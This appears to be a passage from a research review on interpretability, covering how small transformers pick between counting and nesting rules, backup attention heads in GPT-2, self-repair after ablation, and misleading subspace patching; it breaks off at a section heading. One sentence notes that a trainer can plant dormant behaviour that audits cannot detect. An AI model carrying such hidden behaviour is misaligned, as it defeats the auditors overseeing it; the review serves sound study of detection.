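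They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. (An attention head gathers information from other positions in the string, weighting each one.) They trained each of the 18 combinations with five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

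### Which rule won

| Layers | Nesting score of 0% | Nesting score of 90% or more | Rule that weight decay favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 of 90 | 0 of 90 | Counting |
| 2 | 0 of 90 | 15 of 90 | Nesting |
| 3 | 5 of 90 | 13 of 90 | Counting |

The networks cluster around distinct rules, which is why Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, but the clusters are loose. Of the 180 networks with two or three layers, 147 scored between the two columns, and only three rejected every new string. The number of heads made no significant difference, but changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, could move the score by more than 90 points.

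A single ranking of the rules by simplicity does not easily explain these results. Weight decay should favour whichever rule a network can follow with smaller weights, which seems to have been counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, that transformers learned the hierarchical structure of sentences best at an intermediate depth. Architecture matters too, since every LSTM that Li and colleagues trained on the brackets had a nesting score above 60%.

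The training strings also affect which rule is simpler, as Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, showed with the same task. They measured a solution's complexity by its *local learning coefficient*, λ. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε:

V(ε/2) / V(ε) ≈ 2^(−λ)

A low λ means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. For two rules that fit n training examples equally well, Bayesian theory gives:

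log [ P(counting) / P(nesting) ] ≈ (λ_nesting − λ_counting) · log n

Wang and Murfet changed the data to test the hypothesis that gradient descent follows these odds. They added strings such as `(())))`, which would nest properly without the last two symbols. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them raised λ for networks that followed the nesting rule and hardly changed it for those that counted. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and their average nesting score was 0.4%, compared with 31.0% for networks trained on the original data.

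A different set of additions, also rejected by both rules, raised the average to 49.7%. Wang and Murfet had meant these additions to make counting more complex, but they worked by making nesting simpler. More examples of the same kind may never change which of two redundant rules a network uses, as the compression theory predicts, but a different mix of examples can, even if no example distinguishes between the rules.

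### The first-symbol rule

Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket, such as `())(`, and rejected those that began with a closing bracket, such as `))((`. Their nesting score was about 55%, because about 55% of the new strings begin with a closing bracket.

On ordinary data, this rule would accept every properly nested string, since they all begin with an opening bracket. It would also accept half of the strings that should be rejected, such as `()))`, so its accuracy would be only 75%. The 18 networks scored at least 99%, so something else must have determined their answers on ordinary strings.

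Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that helped early in training and that the network later learned to suppress on ordinary strings but not on new ones. One piece of evidence is that many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have passed through the same score of about 55%. The researchers could check individual answers at only five saved checkpoints, where one-layer networks scoring between 54% and 56% almost always answered by the first symbol. Deeper networks passed through the same range without following that rule, so the score alone does not show that a network is using it.

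The other evidence is that all 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned to count, as one would expect if weight decay removes circuits that a network no longer needs on ordinary data.

This explanation lacks direct evidence, because nobody has located the circuit in these networks, traced it back to an early checkpoint, or disabled it to see whether the network then uses counting on new strings. The published chart of the training phases also omits every checkpoint with accuracy below 99% on ordinary strings, so it does not show whether networks used the first symbol on those strings before they learned to count.

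A simpler explanation fits the same results. Let f be +1 if a string begins with an opening bracket and −1 if it begins with a closing one, and let d be the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Suppose a network accepts a string when this number is positive:

score = f − |d|

The strings have even length, so |d| is at least 2 whenever the counts differ, and the network rejects them. A properly nested string has f = 1 and d = 0, so the network accepts it. This rule is right on every ordinary string. On the new strings d is always 0, so the first symbol alone determines the answer. A network like this would look exactly like the 18, though nothing in it would be left over or suppressed. Weight decay could still remove the first-symbol term, because counting alone also fits the data.

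In either case the first-symbol rule is masked on ordinary strings, but an auditor might be able to tell the two cases apart. In the invented network, the first symbol shifts the score on ordinary strings without ever changing the answer, whereas a fully suppressed circuit would not shift the score. The auditor would need to compare the network's raw scores, not its answers, on ordinary strings with the same difference in counts but different first symbols.

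*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) provides some of the missing kind of evidence, but for a different task, in which networks could use either a parity rule or a shortcut based on the largest number. When the shortcut correlated strongly with the label, a shortcut circuit formed early in every network, and a parity circuit later displaced it in the networks that generalised. Neutralising attention raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 42 points in a network that had kept using the shortcut, and lowered it by 28 points in one that had generalised, though the uncertainty on the second figure was 30 points.

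### What weight decay does to a losing mechanism

Research on memorisation explains why weight decay might remove a circuit that is no longer needed to fit the training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A network can fit the training data by memorising the answers or by learning a general method. Networks often memorise first and switch to the general method much later, which is known as grokking.

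Varma and colleagues explain the switch by *efficiency*, which is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given size of weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a general one does not. Above a critical dataset size, weight decay therefore shifts strength from the memorising circuit to the general one. The theory predicts that a network that has generalised will go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough part of the data, and they confirmed this.

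The losing circuit does not always disappear. In their simplified model, scaling a circuit's output by w requires weights of size w^(1/κ) · P, where P is the size needed at full strength and κ is roughly the number of layers. Both circuits give the same answers on the training data, so only their combined strength affects the error there. If the squared sizes add, weight decay divides that strength so as to minimise:

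w_G^(2/κ) · P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) · P_M²

Suppose P_M is twice P_G, where G is the general circuit and M the memorising one. The memorising circuit then keeps a fifth of the total strength when κ is 1, and none when κ is 2 or more. Regularisation can therefore leave a weak second mechanism in place, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights.

Weight decay cannot be the only influence, because grokking also occurs without it, and 12 of the 30 one-layer bracket networks learned to count without it. The type of regularisation also matters. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on arithmetic with some wrong labels and could identify the individual neurons that memorised those labels. Weight decay and dropout reduced the number of these neurons. Batch normalisation only reduced their output, so an auditor would be dealing with a mechanism that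 still exists but has little effect.

### Attention patterns that predict nesting

Li and colleagues had more success with the nesting rule, which they could predict from ordinary strings alone. They looked at where each head directed its attention at the end of the string, where the network produces its answer. A position is a *violation* if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, as at the third symbol of `())(`. They called a head *hierarchical* if its attention separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both.

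Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head had a nesting score above 50%. Of all the networks that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. The rest may have used a method that doesn't need one, since earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with evenly spread attention.

Depth and weight decay also predict which rule a network follows, so the researchers tested whether information about the heads improved the prediction. The table gives the AUC for identifying the networks that followed the nesting rule.

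| Information used | Networks held out at random | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The scores in the first column are inflated for every method because a third of the networks had one layer, and these never had hierarchical heads or followed the nesting rule. In the second column, all the networks in each test had the same depth and weight decay. The training settings were then almost useless for prediction. The attention patterns still helped, although an AUC of 0.73 means many errors remain.

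A second task gave a weaker result. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turned statements into questions. In "The cat will chase the birds that can fly", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a rule that moves either to the front gives the same question. In "The cat that can swim will sleep", only moving the main auxiliary, "will", gives a grammatical question. Some models had an early head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on ordinary sentences. Judging from the reported figures, 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed the grammatical rule on new sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 without one.

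### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

It would be natural to conclude that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head in a bracket network spread its attention evenly over the preceding positions. The effect depended on which of two types of head the network had:

- A *violation-detecting* head always attends more to violations. In networks with these heads on the new strings, the ablation lowered the nesting score.
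- A *sign-matching* head attends to violations if the last position is one, and to the other positions if it is not. In networks with these heads on the new strings, the ablation raised the nesting score.

Sign-matching heads were therefore associated with the nesting rule but interfered with it. The researchers got the same pattern when they ablated one head at a time or replaced its attention with an average. They doubt that these heads are vestigial, because weight decay made them more common. They suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on new strings.

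An auditor with only ordinary strings could not have made this distinction. On the new strings, about 23% of the hierarchical heads lost their pattern, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, ablation tended to lower the nesting score for both types. The suppression appeared only when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings.

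Ablation on ordinary strings would not have helped much either. It reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues think other circuits may make up for the lost attention on ordinary strings, as backup heads do in some language models, but become unreliable on new ones. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect on either kind of sentence.

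### Predicting from a population of networks

A pattern can predict a rule without producing it if the same training process tends to create both. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies link red hair to painkiller tolerance. Dyeing someone's hair would not change how much painkiller they need, but their natural hair colour still helps predict it.

To forecast behaviour on new inputs from an ablation, an auditor has to assume that the ablated component will go on doing the same thing, which often failed here. The correlation needs no such assumption, because it links a pattern on ordinary strings directly to answers on new ones and so already includes the cases in which heads change. (Causal evidence can work too. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which causal features forecast language models' errors better than other features did.)

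Using the pattern to predict a new network's behaviour after the shift requires a population of networks whose behaviour after it is already known. Someone has to think of the shift, build the test and run many networks on it first, and the new network has to resemble them. Training 270 networks with at most 153,000 weights each takes little compute, but no developer could train hundreds of versions of a large language model for this purpose.

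The forecast also covers only the distinction the researchers chose. One-layer networks have no hierarchical heads, whether they count or follow the first symbol. The absence of these heads correctly predicts that a network won't use the nesting rule, but not which of the other two rules it will use. The researchers discovered the first-symbol rule by running the networks on the new strings.

Other groups have found signals in populations of larger models. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned text classifiers that fell into regions of low loss separated by barriers of higher loss. On one task, when the input distribution shifted, models in one region behaved as if word order did not matter, while those in another relied on rough syntactic rules.

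In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits that image classifiers use for each class in different styles of picture. A model scored well if its circuit for a class stayed similar across styles and differed from its circuits for other classes. Across 48 models, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on an unseen style was 0.88. They prove that their estimate of the score becomes reliable as they sample more styles. They assume that a higher score goes with better accuracy, and support this assumption by checking it on trained models.

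Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured how much a network's activations vary within each class of ordinary images. They used these measures to predict which of two published versions of an image network would better recognise new classes after a new last layer was trained. The prediction was right in 73% of the comparisons where the measures clearly favoured one version. Choosing the version with higher ordinary accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

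The same measures did not predict accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of the original images. Ordinary accuracy was the best predictor for those. An auditor therefore needs a population tested on the kind of shift that will occur in deployment.

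## Name completion in GPT-2: backup components that ordinary tests miss

Li and colleagues suspected that other circuits compensated for the ablated attention in the bracket networks, but they did not find those circuits. Researchers have identified individual components that compensate in this way in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

### Name movers and their backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. A model can find it by listing the names so far, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. The measure of performance is the *margin*, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the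 right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads that roughly follows these steps. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others pass this information to three *name movers* near the end of the model, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

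To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers removed all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name to the output, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of the eight had already looked much like name movers. The other four behaved differently, and two of them copied both names equally.

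*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a single sentence template, setting the heads' outputs to zero. The margin started at 2.57.

| Heads removed | Fall in margin, removed together | Sum of falls, removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads together reduced the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. But about half of the margin remained, so these heads are only part of the mechanism.

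Together, the backups already contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. After the name movers were removed, they contributed 1.68, an increase of 1.11. The contribution of the model's other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, an increase of 1.16, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which is direct evidence that the backups' response matters. In the terms used earlier, the backups' ability to supply the name is partly masked while the name movers are working.

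### Why removing a component can do so little damage

Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop spare capacity. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduced the logit of the model's preferred answer, also reduced it less. These two effects were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

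The second effect can look like a backup even though no component has taken over the task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x.

Normalisation can produce apparent repair without any response from another head or MLP. Before it computes the logits, the model divides its final activation vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector. S then falls to S′, and the model scales up everything that remains. If L is the logit of the right answer and D is the part that came directly from the removed head, then:

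change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · L − (S/S′) · D

If L is 10, D is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated this share in several models, using the 2% of words for which each head mattered most. They found that normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

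They also found that self-repair on ordinary text is incomplete and varies greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcompensates, so removing a useful head improves the prediction. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often do much of the repair, but which neurons do it varies between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation for the backup heads. Several heads in successive layers may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it also produces a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, the signal is absent, so a later head does the job. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers also copy names in other kinds of text, even when no head has been removed. In the Mary-and-John task, the backups also start copying names when given the activations that the name movers normally receive. But the explanation cannot cover every head, since the model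 does not seem to compensate at all for the loss of some types.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair after ablation comes from opposition between components that is already present in the intact model, not from a replacement that ablation calls up. On the name task, it classifies all seven heads that fit its account as counterweights. Such opposition could explain some of the compensation from the 133 other heads, which include the negative name movers. The account is harder to reconcile with one of the documented backups, whose direct contribution to the right name was slightly positive before the name movers were removed and tripled afterward.

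### Finding backups by removing the primary components first

Gong and colleagues looked for a way to find backups without already knowing which heads they are. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of primary components, here the three name movers. It measures how much the output depends on each candidate u, first with S present and then with S removed. Let z be the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever has been removed and z₀ for the intact model:

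score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

The function E measures the overall size of a set of logit changes. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each word and averaged over the prompts. E is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be, because such a change leaves the probabilities the same. Subtracting the second term removes the importance that a component had before S was removed, so a high score means that the component became more important when S was removed.

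The paper's first proposition explains why measuring the intact model may not be enough. Let q be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are not. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The logits are:

z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here w is a fixed pattern of changes to the logits, and n does not appear. When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. The two components then have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three measurements is the same for both. When q is 0, removing b eliminates w, while removing n still does nothing.

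This limit applies to measuring components one at a time in the intact model, but not to comparing components with each other or reading the weights.

The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each alone. Interactions among larger groups are defined similarly. With three primary heads, a candidate has seven interactions that involve at least one of them. In their second proposition, Gong and colleagues prove that removing all three heads changes the candidate's effect by exactly the sum of these seven interactions. The extra measurement therefore gives the sum without measuring each interaction, but it cannot show how much each one contributes, and interactions of opposite sign may cancel.

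They tested the method by ranking the 141 heads other than the name movers and checking how well each ranking separated the eight documented backups from the rest.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with a matched wrong set removed | about 0.40 |
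| Similarity to the name movers' activity, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

For the fourth row, the researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. Removing these trios did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much their removal disrupts the model. Normalisation was not responsible either, since holding it fixed raised the AUC to 0.983. The method is less precise at the top of its ranking, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

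The last two rows show that GPT-2's backups are less well hidden than the one in the proposition. Their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, and they attend to the right name before anything is removed. These signals partly reflect depth, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, conditional co-ablation still reached 0.909, while the other two measures fell to 0.776 and 0.788. The attention measure also requires knowing what a name mover attends to.

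The test somewhat favours conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five likely backups using only measurements of the intact model. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing one head at a time.

A circuit that includes the backup heads can still be an incomplete description of the model. Wang and colleagues proposed a test of *completeness*, in which removing any set of the circuit's components must have the same effect on the circuit and the full model. Their 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, reproduced 87% of the margin but failed the hardest version of this test. A search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's margin and the full model's up to 3.09 apart.

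Gong and colleagues used a narrower test that removes only the name movers and compares how far the margin falls in the full model and in the circuit. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding the eight heads with the largest effect after removal, without the subtraction, reduced the gap to 0.18, but only one of these eight was a documented backup. A smaller gap therefore does not prove that the added heads are backups.

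The evidence that the method works elsewhere is weaker. In eight other language models, the researchers removed four heads that help continue repeated sequences, along with the ten heads that scored highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones. In GPT-2, they also compared the scores with direct measurements of how much each head contributed to repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. The method also needs someone to supply the primary components, so it cannot help an auditor who has not yet found the active mechanism.

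### A backup that is silent on every ordinary input

GPT-2's backups leave traces in the intact model, but a backup need not do so. Consider an invented network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in training: both are 0 or both are 1. The network has a primary part p, a backup b and an output y:

p = x₁

b = max(0, x₂ − p)

y = p + b

x₁ and x₂ are each a sufficient feature, but the backup outputs 0 on every training example. If x₁ fails and stays at 0 while x₂ is 1, the backup outputs 1 and the answer is still right.

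A variant of this network multiplies the backup's output by a constant c before adding it, so that y = p + c · b. When c is 1, this simplifies to y = max(x₁, x₂). On ordinary inputs, every activation and every answer is the same whether c is 1, 0 or −1. Recording more of those activations therefore cannot reveal c, for the same reason that it could not reveal the effect of a unit active only on blue triangles. Testing the network with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 does reveal c, because the network's answer is then c. Reading the weights also reveals it directly.

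Ablating one part at a time is misleading here, as in the earlier example where either A or B was enough for the right answer. In that example, when both inputs are 1, removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, and only removing both reduces it to 0.

The backup produces no output on ordinary data only because the two inputs match exactly. If x₂ were sometimes slightly larger than x₁, the backup would produce small outputs on that data, and an auditor might notice them. Reading the weights is easy only because the network is tiny. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant dormant behaviour that no efficient test will detect, in some cases even a test with access to the weights.

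### Ablation and changed inputs can wake different backups

In the invented network, the backup responds both when someone removes the primary part and when x₁ fails. A small change to the backup's inputs can make it respond in one case but not the other. All three versions of the backup below are inactive in training, when x₁ and x₂ are equal.

| Backup computes | Output with primary removed, x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Output with nothing removed, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
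|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₂ − p) | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x₁ − p) | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 1 |

The second backup is a spare copy of the primary part. It takes over when the primary part is ablated, but it depends on the same feature, so it doesn't help when that feature fails. The third backup responds to a disagreement between the inputs, and removing the primary part on ordinary data does not activate it. An auditor who relied on ablation would wrongly expect the second network to work without x₁, and would miss the backup in the third.

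Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can also put a model in an internal state that no input would produce, so the response may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Activation patches can similarly trigger pathways that a model does not normally use.

The GPT-2 evidence mostly concerns backups like the second one. The name movers and most of their backups copy the same name from the same sentence, and nobody has shown that the backups use a different cue to choose it. They are spare components, not an alternative feature such as shape in a network that relies on colour.

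There is very little evidence that dormant components take over when the inputs change. The Waterbirds networks could classify birds on grey backgrounds without any change to their weights, but the bird had already been contributing to their answers. The leftover circuit suspected in the bracket networks would be an example if someone located it. The backup name movers are active in other kinds of text, so some inputs engage them, but this doesn't show that those inputs had first disabled the name movers.

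Wang and colleagues disrupted the main mechanism by adding a sentence to the input that mentioned Mary again, so that both names appeared twice and repetition no longer identified the right one. The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. If any backup responded, it did not fully compensate, possibly because the backup name movers depend on the same information about repeated names. The researchers did not trace what happened inside the model.

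*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a more suitable experiment. It studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs and disrupts groups of attention heads during recovery to test whether particular heads are responsible. Showing that such heads were dormant would also require disrupting them on clean inputs and finding little effect.

### Searches for backups in other circuits

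Not every circuit seems to have a backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle studied how four models, including GPT-2 small, choose between a person and a thing to complete a sentence in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing. In each model, they looked for the smallest set of connections that could account for at least 85% of the difference between such sentences. The set contained 1.74% of the connections in one model and 7% to 13% in the others.

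Cutting only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced that figure to below 10% in every model. Punzo and colleagues then searched again after removing the most important connections and, in a separate test, after removing the whole circuit. They found no strong backup circuit in either case.

The contrast with the name movers may be partly due to where the cuts were made. One of the highest-ranked connections carried the input to the first MLP layer, so cutting it could remove information that any later backup needed. The name movers act near the end of the network, when that information is already available to other heads.

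The search also used only one kind of sentence. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible answers, GPT-2's circuit was right 5% of the time and the full model 86%. For a Llama model, the figures were 17% and 94%. Components outside the circuit must therefore help on the new sentences, but these results do not show whether those components were inactive on the original ones.

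Features can also be redundant because their effects overlap, without any of them acting as a backup. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed groups of internal features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two related features together produced about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three produced about 59%, because removing one feature had already done some of the damage that removing the next would do. In GPT-2, removing the name movers and backups together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because each group had made up for the loss of the other when only one was removed.

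Methods that analyse the weights can miss backups too. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and keeps as few as possible while still reproducing the model's output on chosen inputs. If two mechanisms do the same job, one may be enough, and the method then tends to leave out the other. To check for this, Vigouroux and Sharkey remove the same piece from the extracted circuit and, separately, from the full model. If the removal damages the circuit much more, the full model probably contains a duplicate that the method left out.

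They first tried this check on a small network built to have duplicates. The network had two attention layers and learned to copy a number. Training randomly disabled each layer 40% of the time, so either layer could do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. They also saw preliminary signs that it had missed some redundant parts of a four-layer language model's circuit for CSS, the code that styles web pages. They saw no such signs in a 12-layer model's circuit for completing two common lines of Python. But the check works only when a duplicate compensates almost completely, and it could assess only a small fraction of the pieces, so it could have missed partial backups like those in GPT-2.

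## Subspace patching: tests that credit a pathway the network does not use

The tests on GPT-2 could miss a pathway that the network was able to use. Patching can also cause the opposite error, in which the intervention switches on a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs and an auditor reports that pathway as the mechanism behind the network's answers.

The risk comes from patching only part of a component's activation. Networks often spread one feature over many neurons, so researchers look for a direction in the activation vector that carries it and replace only the value along that direction. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B changes B's activation h_B to:

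h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

### Three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this *subspace patching* can mislead, using a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies its input to its output through the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second neuron could change the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0.

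Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5. The two hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | Hidden state after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two states have values of 1/√2 and 5/√2 along the direction. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times the direction, which adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference in the disconnected neuron's value between the two inputs and adds half of it to the dormant neuron. Copying both neurons' values in full would have left the output at 1.

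An auditor who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the input through the network, as the third neuron does.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small as it completed a sentence about Mary and John. Before the name movers act, the model computes whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers looked for this information with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output.

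They searched the MLP in layer 8, which the earlier circuit analysis had found to contribute little. They also searched the *residual stream* after that layer, the running sum of layer outputs, which later layers read. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in margin | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
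| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations affect nothing downstream. An experimenter can therefore split any direction into a connected part, which affects the output, and a disconnected part, which does not. If patching the connected part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the full direction, as in the MLP, the full patch's effect depends on variation in the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also recommend checking which part varies more between inputs, and comparing the result with a patch of the whole component.

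The residual-stream direction passed these tests. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something later, so "connected" here means that the three name movers can read the direction. The researchers also traced which heads write to it and checked how it behaves on ordinary text. They advise searching for directions in the residual stream because everything the model computes at a given word has to pass through it.

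The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, and DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect. A wide random layer preserves information about the name's position, and its output can shift the residual stream in almost any direction, so DAS can find such a direction whatever the MLP has learned. For the same reason, Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that exchange information.

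They found a stronger version of the result on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along learned directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they patched either the connected part alone or the whole MLP. They also showed that a common way of editing facts, a rank-1 change to an MLP's output weights, works in much the same way. This explains an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

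### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. They argue that the proposed test would also reject good explanations.

Their example is the third neuron above. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone accepts.

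This calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and patching along the rescaled part gives 5. But the test still fails to separate good directions from bad ones in this network. The output depends on the hidden state only through 2h₂ + h₃, so the connected part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). Patching along it always gives 5, so the misleading direction would pass too. The test is more useful in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs and different directions have different connected parts.

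A deeper objection concerns the choice of axes. Let a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. The same network is then:

y = √2·a + √2·b + h₃ = x − x + x

In this description, the "illusory" direction a carries the input to the output, but b cancels its contribution. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one description over the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for the small network, but reply that heads and MLPs in a language model do visibly different jobs, and that near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common. The experiment with random weights supports their argument, since those weights were not trained to cancel.

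Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right, so they interpret a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. A fall in margin can mislead, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the margin without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often carry the same signal, so a component that halves the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

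Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the factual recall experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but the name task used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Neither group thinks the model relies on the MLP for the name's position. When Wu and colleagues did their own search for that information, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for the best direction in the MLP. A strict requirement that patches change the answer would have avoided the error here, but not on factual recall, where the misleading patches did change the answer.

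### How the training objective inflates an effect

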